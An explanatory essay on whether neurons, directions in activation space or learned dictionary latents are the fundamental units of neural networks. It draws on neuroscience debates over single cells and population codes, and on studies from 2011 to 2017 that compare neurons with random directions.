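# Neurons, directions and dictionary latents as candidate fundamental units of neural networks

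## What a unit of a neural network is, and what would make one fundamental

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the steps, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in them. A trained network can name the animal in a photograph or continue a paragraph of English without its makers having decided which part recognises the dog or keeps track of the verb. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts do by reverse-engineering trained networks, but they disagree about which parts to look for. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the fundamental units are "features", which it identified with directions in a layer's activity. Others have since argued for entries in learned dictionaries, pieces of the weights, or neurons.

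### Layers, neurons and directions

A layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. For each number in the output, it multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the constant is 0, weights of 1 and 1 give 3, which ReLU leaves at 3, while weights of 1 and −3 give −1, which becomes 0. Without a nonlinear function between them, two layers could be replaced by one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

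A neuron is one element of a layer's output after the nonlinear function has acted on each element separately. Its value on a given input is its activation. A layer of 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 activations. This vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron.

The early work studied convolutional networks, a type of image network in which a layer slides one small grid of weights across the whole image, computing the same thing at every position. The result is a map of activations called a channel, which researchers count as one neuron. The weights that link a channel to a channel in the next layer also form a grid, which is 5 by 5 in an example from Olah and colleagues. Each weight in this grid gives the earlier channel's influence on the later one at one relative position.

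The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, emphasised, the stream at any depth is therefore just a sum: the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Attention layers contain several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token by itself. Leaving aside a rescaling step, an MLP layer with ReLU computes

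$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the vector in the stream, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. The neurons are the elements of $\text{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1)$. There are typically four times as many of them in one layer as the stream has dimensions, and the MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

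A direction is a vector in activation space that gives a weight to each element of a layer. If two neurons have activations 3 and 4, the value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Reading a single neuron is the special case where the direction lies along an axis, so (1, 0) gives 3, the activation of the first neuron. The direction (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), gives 0. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 0) therefore describe the same activations in two coordinate systems, and arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer either.

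The architecture can give a reason to treat some axes as special. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends on where the axes are. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the point is first rotated by 45 degrees, it lands on roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Axes that the architecture makes special in this way are called a privileged basis. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared this to a processor whose operations act on bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in a byte. Neurons are therefore an obvious first guess at the units of an MLP layer. The residual stream has no privileged basis, and so no obvious first guess, because one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave the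 same.

The word "feature" cuts across all this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that authors use it both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the property of the input which that thing represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even among things inside the network, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits as current meanings. (A circuit is a set of units and the weighted connections between them that together compute something.)

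### Why analysis needs parts at all

The number of states a layer can be in grows exponentially with its number of neurons. If every neuron could only be on or off, 10 neurons would have 1,024 joint states, and 512 neurons would have about 10^154. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small language model with 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Nobody can inspect that many states one by one, and they saw no way to understand or search the space except by splitting it into components that people can understand one at a time.

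The memory of a running program has an astronomical number of possible states, yet a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer the program by dividing its memory into variables and working out what each one stands for. In Olah's analogy, a network's weights are the program's instructions and its activations are the memory. A weight explains little until one knows what it connects, just as an instruction to add five to x explains little without knowing what x is.

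The division helps only if each piece keeps its meaning whatever the other pieces are doing. An analyst has 512 things to learn if the 512 pieces are independent, but about 10^154 combinations to consider if the meaning of each piece depends on all the others. Even mild mixing makes analysis harder. When a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

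There are a few narrow ways around the problem, such as studying toy networks with very few inputs or looking only at small changes around a single input. For transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out the weights and describe the model in terms of input tokens and output predictions, without interpreting the states in between. That approach no longer works once a single MLP layer with ReLU is added. In other cases, researchers choose the parts before the analysis, even when they use methods they call unsupervised, and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the analysis will fail if they choose the wrong ones.

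### Six tests for a fundamental unit

Six demands recur in the arguments about which parts are the right ones, though few authors make all six. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reserve the word "canonical" for a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic, which covers three of them. In full:

1. Understandable alone: a person can describe when the unit is active, and what its activity leads to, without reference to the other units.
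2. Used: the network's later steps depend on the unit, and in the way the description predicts.
3. Complete: the units together account for everything the layer represents.
4. Indivisible: no unit breaks down into simpler units.
5. Independent of the method's settings: the same units turn up whatever choices the researcher makes in looking for them.
6. Recurring: separately trained networks contain the same units.

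Neurons easily meet many of these criteria. The network uses them, since the next step of the computation takes their activations as its input. Their activations fix the layer's output exactly, so nothing is missing. Which neurons exist also doesn't depend on a researcher's settings. But some neurons are hard to understand. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Bricken and colleagues described one in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to only one. Whether a polysemantic neuron is divisible depends on whether one means its activation, which is a single number, or its meaning, which is easily split into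 separate properties.

The opposite failure is a unit that makes sense to a person but plays no part in the computation. Researchers often search for a property with a linear probe, a direction fitted so that the reading along it predicts, say, whether a picture contains a dog's head. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah described how this can mislead. Just before the layer in which an image network has a dog-head detector, there is a layer with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A weighted sum of those predicts dog heads very well, so a probe will find a "dog detector" there, although the layer is better understood as having only the snout, fur and eye detectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of probes, dictionary methods and even causal analyses that gave plausible explanations of untrained, randomly initialised networks. A plausible description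 is therefore weak evidence unless the same method gives a clearly worse one for a random network.

To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers change or remove it (removal is called ablation) and observe what happens. An effect on the output isn't enough to show use, because changing the activations along almost any direction will alter the output slightly. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a unit's causal relevance, which such an experiment can establish, from its causal role. Establishing a role requires a stated hypothesis about what operation the unit performs, with predictions about which later quantities should change and which should not. Interventions can also understate a unit's importance. For example, when researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount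 that varies from input to input.

Units that can be divided further also tend to depend on the researcher's settings, and a toy example from Leask and colleagues shows why. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn a dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can give one to each colour and each shape, so a blue square needs two active latents. A dictionary of nine can give one to each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Training penalises active latents, so it favours the combinations whenever the dictionary has room for them. Both dictionaries describe all the coloured shapes, and every latent in both is easy to understand. But "blue square" is a compound, and whether it gets its own latent depends on the dictionary size the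 researcher picked. Fixing the size does not fully determine the latents, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that they vary even when the training data is held constant.

Completeness matters most for claims that something is absent. Olah hoped that researchers who want to show that a model will never lie could enumerate a complete set of its features. With an incomplete set, they can report only that they found no sign of lying in the part they examined. Neurons form a complete set but are hard to interpret. Dictionary latents tend to be easier to interpret, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that even the large dictionaries now feasible do not yet give a reliable inventory of a trained model's features.

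It is easy to overestimate how often the same unit appears in different networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several image networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. A high correlation between two units does not make them the same unit, because a detector for fur texture in one network and a detector for dog bodies in another will be active on many of the same pictures. One would have to show that both units respond to the same property, and preferably that similar weights produce that response.

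### A fact about the network, or advice on how to study it

"Fundamental" can have a factual or a methodological sense. The factual sense is that a network has a correct division into parts, whether or not anyone finds it, much as a chemical compound has a definite composition. To call a unit fundamental in the methodological sense is to recommend it, on the grounds that researchers who work with it will understand and predict more than those who work with something else. Olah and colleagues meant both, presenting their claims as facts about networks and also as "normative claims" about which way of looking at a network is useful. Three years later, Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, although they thought that the recurrence of features across models favoured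 the former.

A unit might be useful without being real, since it may belong to just one of several equally good ways to divide up the same network. It might also be real but of no use to people, if it corresponds to nothing they have a concept for. Olah preferred a definition that allows for such units, on which features are whatever independent units a network's representation decomposes into. This weakens the requirement that a unit be understandable alone, because it only has to be separable from the rest and doesn't need a human name.

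In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have gone furthest toward making the factual reading testable. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list of M, and that the directions are distinct enough to identify from the vector which ones were summed. They then prove that any other list that describes the vectors exactly must use at least K directions for some vectors, and at least 2K if the list is shorter than M. If another list has the same M and K, it contains the same directions in a different order.

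The proof also assumes that the network uses every combination of K directions, in sufficiently varied proportions. The coloured shapes don't meet this condition, since no shape is both red and blue. A single "blue square" latent also works only while blueness and squareness keep a fixed ratio. The theorem and the toy example are therefore compatible, and it remains to be seen which of them real networks resemble.

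Peng and colleagues tested this on two large models that turn text into vectors. If there is a fixed list, larger dictionaries should keep most of what smaller ones found and add to it. About 70 percent of the entries in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different text shared 26 to 59 percent of their entries. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, pairs mostly shared none and at most 15 percent. The dictionaries were much more stable than one would expect if the divisions were arbitrary, but they fell well short of a single list, since about 30 percent of the smaller dictionaries' entries had no match in at least one larger dictionary.

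Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels alone is the real mechanism. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. To be useful, a unit must still be understandable and the network must still use it, but dependence on dictionary size is less of a problem because different sizes can suit different purposes. Leask and colleagues, who are unsure whether canonical units exist, suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

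Hu and colleagues take a position in between. They suggest that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that can be overturned by either the behaviour to be explained or evidence from neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population can still carry out the computation without it. If they find a pattern across a population, they should check whether a few neurons would explain the behaviour just as well.

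Even then, experiments may not be able to single out one answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description at all. It recounts a case involving networks trained on group operations, from abstract algebra. One team worked out the algorithm such a network had learned. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, based on different mathematical objects. A third showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them.

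## Single cells or populations: the same question in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had to choose between single neurons and combinations of neurons as the basic unit decades before anyone tried to reverse-engineer an artificial network. A neuron in a brain is a cell that sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and its firing rate roughly corresponds to an artificial neuron's activation. Once researchers could record from one cell at a time, they looked for the stimulus that made it fire most, and many took that stimulus to be what the cell represented.

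### The single cell as the unit of perception

Early recordings from the frog's eye showed that each fibre of the optic nerve responds only to changes of light within a small patch of the retina, its receptive field. In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow found that, for some fibres, light at the edge of the field weakens the response to light at the centre. These fibres are also very sensitive to movement. Their responses depend on the pattern of light across an area, which a single brightness value can't capture.

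Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, went further by showing frogs things they might eat or flee from, as well as spots of light. They used magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere while recording from the optic nerve. They found four main groups of fibres, which responded to lasting contrast, to small dark convex shapes, to moving edges and to dimming. A fibre of the second group did not respond to a colour photograph of flowers and grass waved in front of the eye. It responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object and photograph moved together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres of this group "bug perceivers".

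The label depended on an explicit rule that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most. The rule was practical, since measuring the response to every possible pattern would involve too many variables. Much of the later labelling of neurons, in brains and in artificial networks, relies on the same rule. It fails when a cell also responds to something that nobody tested.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962) showed cats still and moving shapes while advancing an electrode through the visual cortex, so that they would also find cells that are silent without a stimulus. Cells they called "simple" responded to a bar at one angle in one place, while "complex" cells responded to a bar at one angle anywhere in a larger area. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, described Hubel and Wiesel's explanation in terms of logic. A simple cell adds up inputs that together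 make a bar and responds well only to the whole bar, which is roughly an AND. A complex cell adds up the responses of simple cells with the same angle and different positions, which is roughly an OR.

If the brain repeated these steps often enough, it might end up with cells for whole objects. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967 that it does, and called such cells "gnostic" units. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name that became common, "grandmother cell", to a joke Lettvin told his students around 1969. In the joke, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother. The surgeon removes all such cells from a patient, who still understands what a mother is but can no longer conceive of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Thousands of cells stand for one concept in this story, so losing a few would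 make no difference.

Gross and his colleagues found cells in monkeys that responded selectively to hands and faces. Even the most selective face cells usually fired for a variety of other faces too, though more weakly, so Gross concluded that a specialised group of cells probably represents each particular face.

In 1972 Barlow turned the single-cell view into an explicit theory, a "neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology". The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces its five propositions, which in outline are:

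1. To understand the nervous system, one should study how individual cells interact, rather than anything larger or smaller.
2. The sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Experience and development match each neuron's trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, to patterns that recur in what the senses receive.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as what a word stands for.
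5. A high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

The older neuron doctrine, which the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal championed in the late nineteenth century, holds that the nervous system consists of separate cells rather than one continuous web. Barlow's doctrine is about what the activity of those cells means, and it could be false even if Cajal's anatomical claim is true.

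Barlow thought a percept needs several cells rather than one cell per concept. He called them "cardinal" cells because William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell, and there are more cardinals than popes. The vision scientist David Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain observes what the cells do, but he objected to the doctrine because he thought a description of cells and their influences on one another leaves out what the computation is for.

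### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known evidence for highly selective cells comes from people with epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes to find where a patient's seizures begin, which lets researchers record from nearby cells while the patient looks at pictures. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight such patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. In a first session, they showed about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person, place, animal or object that had produced a response.

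They recorded from 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and the rest were combined signals from cells they could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. They called a unit invariant if its firing distinguished the pictures of one person or thing from all the other pictures better than it distinguished any of 99 randomly chosen sets. Fifty-one units were invariant by this test, which is 38.6 percent of those that responded and about 5 percent of all those recorded.

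In one patient, a unit in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and weakly or not at all for the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her printed name. A printed name doesn't look like a face, so this unit can't have been responding to appearance alone. But only eight of the 132 responsive units fired for both a person or object and its name.

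Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons not to infer that each of these cells codes for only one thing. First, some units, including eight of the invariant ones, responded to two different people or objects. Second, half an hour of pictures covers a tiny part of what a person can recognise. Third, they had quickly found pictures that made cells respond. If a cell responded to only one of the many thousands of things a patient knows, a hundred pictures would almost never include the right one.

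Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made the third argument quantitative. Let *a* be the share of all stimuli to which a cell responds. For a grandmother cell, *a* is one divided by the number of things the person can recognise, while a fully distributed code would have *a* near one half. Suppose that all values of *a* are equally likely beforehand and that a cell responds to *r* of *S* pictures. The probability density of *a* is then

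$$f(a \mid r) = (S+1)\binom{S}{r}\,a^{r}(1-a)^{S-r}$$

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1 percent and has a mean of about 2 percent. A true grandmother cell and a cell that responds to one thing in a hundred can therefore give the same result, so one perfectly selective recording is weak evidence that a cell is a grandmother cell.

Waydo and colleagues extended the calculation to all the cells recorded together in a session, including those that never responded, and applied it to 1,425 units from 11 patients. They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. At 0.54 percent, a typical picture would activate about 5 million of the roughly one billion cells in the region. If a person recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would represent 50 to 150 of them. This is a sparse code, in which any one stimulus activates a small share of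 the cells and each cell responds to a small share of stimuli. The true value of *a* could be lower, because the electrodes miss silent cells and the patients saw mostly familiar things.

It can also be unclear what a selective cell is selective for. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, recorded from 3,581 neurons in 19 patients. In one experiment they showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and found 155 neurons selective for identity, 102 of which responded to more than one celebrity. They then used an artificial network trained on faces to arrange the photographs by appearance. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the preferred celebrities fell within a single region of this map, where faces shared features such as skin tone or eye shape. A neuron that seemed to stand for several unrelated people could therefore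 be responding to one set of shared visual features. This does not explain the Halle Berry unit. Cao and colleagues suggest that the visual cells are an intermediate step towards cells for particular people.

*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) supports a more distributed picture. In its recordings from 721 neurons in 24 people, information about five categories of images was spread across populations, and each neuron contributed only at particular moments. The same region can apparently look sparse or distributed depending on whether a study tests for individuals or for broad categories.

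None of these recordings shows that the brain relies on the selective cells. *Grandmother cells* (2016) argues that it doesn't, partly because there are no reported cases of patients losing the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. That is weak evidence if the cells for one person are scattered among cells for others, since an ordinary injury wouldn't destroy only those cells. Lettvin's imaginary operation would be a proper test, but nobody can perform it on a person.

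### Codes spread over many cells

The case for populations began with cells that are not very selective. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they reached in various directions. Each cell fired most for one preferred direction, and its rate fell off roughly as the cosine of the angle between that direction and the actual one. No single cell specified the movement precisely, so the researchers represented each cell by an arrow in its preferred direction, scaled the arrow by the cell's change in firing, and added all the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction of the reach.

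Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and the arm moves diagonally up and to the right. Relative to their average rates, the first two cells change by +0.71 and the other two by −0.71. Multiplying each cell's preferred direction by its change and adding the results gives (1.41, 1.41), the correct diagonal, although no cell prefers it. Each coordinate of the sum is a weighted combination of the cells' activity, so the method amounts to reading directions in activation space. Its success shows that the cells' activity contains the direction of movement, but not that the rest of the brain extracts it by the same sum.

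Connectionists, psychologists who modelled the mind with artificial networks, were having a parallel argument. In a localist model, each unit stands for one thing, such as a word. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units stands for each thing and each unit helps represent many things. By this definition, even the Jennifer Aniston cells belong to a distributed code if Waydo and colleagues' estimate is right. According to Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, the three also held that this cooperation between units is essentially irreducible, which would mean that a layer can't be split into parts that can be understood separately.

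They were aware of a difficulty that Bau also describes. If one group of units represents a point's horizontal position and another group its vertical position, they can represent one point without ambiguity. But the points (1, 2) and (3, 4), shown together, activate the same units as (1, 4) and (3, 2), so the active units don't show which coordinates belong together. Units that respond to particular combinations of horizontal and vertical position remove the ambiguity, though many more of them may be needed.

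In their 2013 work on mixed selectivity, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues described another reason why combinations are useful. A cell has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several aspects of a task at once. Let *x* be 1 when a monkey sees a certain picture and *y* be 1 when a certain rule applies, and suppose the monkey should respond when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of *x* and *y* followed by a threshold gets all four cases right. A cell that adds *x* and *y* doesn't help, since its activity is also a weighted sum. But if another cell is active only when both are 1, with activity *z* = *xy*, then *x* + *y* − 2*z* gives the correct answer every time.

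Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures, and found many cells with nonlinear mixtures of this kind. The mixtures gave the population's activity high dimensionality: it varied in many independent ways, so a simple readout could make many different distinctions. Dimensionality dropped when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the mixtures matter for behaviour, although this evidence is correlational. The findings also count against treating every cell with several meanings as a defect. A localist can answer that a cell for "this picture under this rule" has a single, compound meaning that is perfectly clear.

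Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued in 2019 for a "neural population doctrine", the view that populations are the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden set out a version for cognitive neuroscience in 2021. They describe the joint activity of many cells as a point in an activation space, and study how that point moves, which directions carry information about the task and which low-dimensional surfaces the activity stays on. An individual cell then matters mainly as one coordinate of the space. The shift was also partly practical, since researchers could by then record from many cells at once.

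Localists had already replied to the argument that selective cells respond to too many things. In *Psychological Review* in 2009, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers pointed out that localist models allow a cell to respond to things other than its own concept. In a model with one unit per word, a word also slightly activates the units for similar words, but each unit still stands for one word. A face cell that fires weakly for other faces is therefore compatible with a localist code. Discover (2009) presented this as a call to take Lettvin's surgeon seriously. *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019) argues that showing grandmother cells are possible is not enough to justify bringing them back. Bowers's argument does show that a cell that responds to several faces need not represent several faces. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can no longer tell from recordings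 alone what a cell represents.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field had worked out a position between the two in 1996. They assumed that any small patch of a natural image is a sum of basic patterns, $I = \sum_i a_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is a pattern and $a_i$ is how much of it the patch contains. They then had a computer learn the patterns from photographs of natural scenes by making the following quantity small:

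$$\Big\| I - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. In the second, $S$ is a penalty, such as the absolute value of $a_i$, that favours solutions with most amounts near zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The learned patterns were small, localised stripes at various angles, much like the receptive fields of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells. Principal component analysis, which has no such penalty, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch.

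In this scheme several patterns combine to represent one image, as in a distributed code, but few are active at a time and each can be described separately. The resemblance to simple cells suggests that sparseness helps to explain why the visual cortex is organised as it is, but it doesn't prove that the cortex minimises this quantity. The patterns don't have to line up with existing neurons and can outnumber them, which is why researchers could later apply the method to the activations of language models. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse coding as the step that separates features a network has mixed together, and connects it to the older debate about brains.

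### What carried over to artificial networks

The circuits researchers took over much of the single-cell tradition, including its methods and its view that a single neuron is worth studying. To show that certain neurons in an image network detect curves, Olah and colleagues collected the images that most excited those neurons, tested them with artificial curves and measured their tuning curves. A tuning curve shows how a cell's response changes as one property of the stimulus varies, such as the angle of a line. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) note in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* that such graded responses are ubiquitous in the visual cortex. Olah and colleagues also looked for families of neurons that respond to the same thing at different angles, so that rotating an image shifts the response from one member to the next. They credit the neuroscientist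 Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of families.

An artificial network is far easier to examine than a brain, however. Waydo and colleagues note that 120 to 140 cells may lie within range of one type of electrode in the hippocampus, but that researchers typically identify only one to five of them. Researchers rarely know how those few are connected. In an artificial network, they can read every weight, and every activation on as many inputs as they like. Olah and colleagues could therefore check how earlier neurons produce a neuron's response and which later neurons use it. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation of how it works, and it behaved much like the original.

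Biological and artificial neurons also differ in timing. A cell's spikes can carry information in when they occur, whereas a neuron in an ordinary image network has a single activation for each position in an image, so researchers have less to decode and can't miss information carried by timing. Access to every activation doesn't settle whether to describe a layer by its individual neurons or by other directions. But it does let researchers choose any direction in a layer, find the images that score highest along it, and check whether those images have any less in common than the ones that most activate a single neuron.

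## Neurons against random directions in artificial networks, 2013 to 2019

In 2013, researchers compared single neurons with random directions and found that the images scoring highest along random directions seemed to have just as much in common as those scoring highest on neurons. A more careful measurement in 2017 suggested that neurons were more meaningful than random directions. There was also evidence that both directions and single neurons can carry meaning, but it came from different kinds of network.

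### Evidence for directions and for neurons

The best-known evidence for directions comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words tends to correspond to a constant offset between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". In two dimensions, for example, man could be (1, 0), woman (1, 1) and king (3, 0). The result is then (3, 1), which is where queen should be if the step from male to female is always (0, 1).

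Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a test from 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer counted only if the nearest vector belonged to the exact word expected, so a synonym was wrong. Their skip-gram model, which learns by predicting the words around each word, answered 55 percent of the questions about meaning and 59 percent of those about grammar correctly. Guessing from its vocabulary of 82,000 words would get almost none right. However, the search excluded the words in the question, which makes the arithmetic look more exact than it is, because "king" may lie closer to the result than "queen" does.

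The skip-gram model applies no elementwise nonlinear function to its word vectors, so they have no privileged basis, like the residual stream, and there was little reason to treat their individual elements as units. Word vectors therefore show that directions can carry meaning, but we can't infer from them what happens in a layer with ReLU.

The early evidence for neurons as fundamental units came from image networks. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) wanted to know whether something like a grandmother cell could arise without labelled images. They trained a network with a billion connections on frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces, using the best of 20 thresholds for each neuron. The best neuron was right 81.7 percent of the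 time, compared with 67 percent for the best neuron before training and 64.8 percent for always answering "no face". The best neurons for cat faces and human bodies reached about 75 and 77 percent. But the comparison did not include combinations of neurons from the same layer, which might have done better.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model with 4,096 neurons to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on this neuron alone classified film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, against 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096. When the researchers held the neuron at a high or low value during text generation, the model wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews.

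The sentiment neuron is easy to understand and affects the output, but the network can apparently do without it. Leavitt and Morcos report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019 and found minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. The other neurons together presumably carry much of the same information.

### Random directions that look meaningful

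The usual way to show what a neuron means is to collect the images that excite it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether this works any better for neurons than for other directions. If $\phi(x)$ is the vector of a layer's activations on image $x$, the top image for neuron $i$ is

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

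where $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images kept out of training, $e_i$ is the neuron's axis, and the angle brackets mean the value along that axis. They replaced $e_i$ with a random direction $v$ and looked at the top images again.

In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the top images for both neurons and random directions also looked coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the semantic information in the high layers. They considered the word vectors stronger evidence for the same view.

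Szegedy and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, without a score. Top images might also look alike along any direction because a trained network tends to place similar images near one another in activation space. The few points furthest out in a given direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and hence similar, even if nothing later in the network depends on that direction. The experiment is a good reason to distrust top images as evidence about neurons, but it is much weaker evidence that a random direction means as much as a neuron does. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that such an analysis leaves the behaviour on all other images unexplained.

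### Counting detectors while rotating the axes

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a score over a whole dataset. They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in all images. They enlarged the neuron's activation map to the size of the image, marked the regions above this level, and compared them with the labelled region for every concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

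$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the region where neuron $k$ is highly active in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the images. If each region covers 100 pixels and they share 20, the score is 20/180, or 0.11. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size exceed it if they share about 8 percent of their area. However, Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds gave the same ordering of networks.

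They then tested Szegedy's conclusion on the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. They rotated the activation space at random, treated the 256 new axes as if they were neurons, and counted how many different concepts had a detector. The count fell by 80 percent. If meaning belonged to the space as a whole, the count should have stayed about the same, although the particular concepts might have changed. When they rotated the axes gradually, the count declined as the rotation grew.

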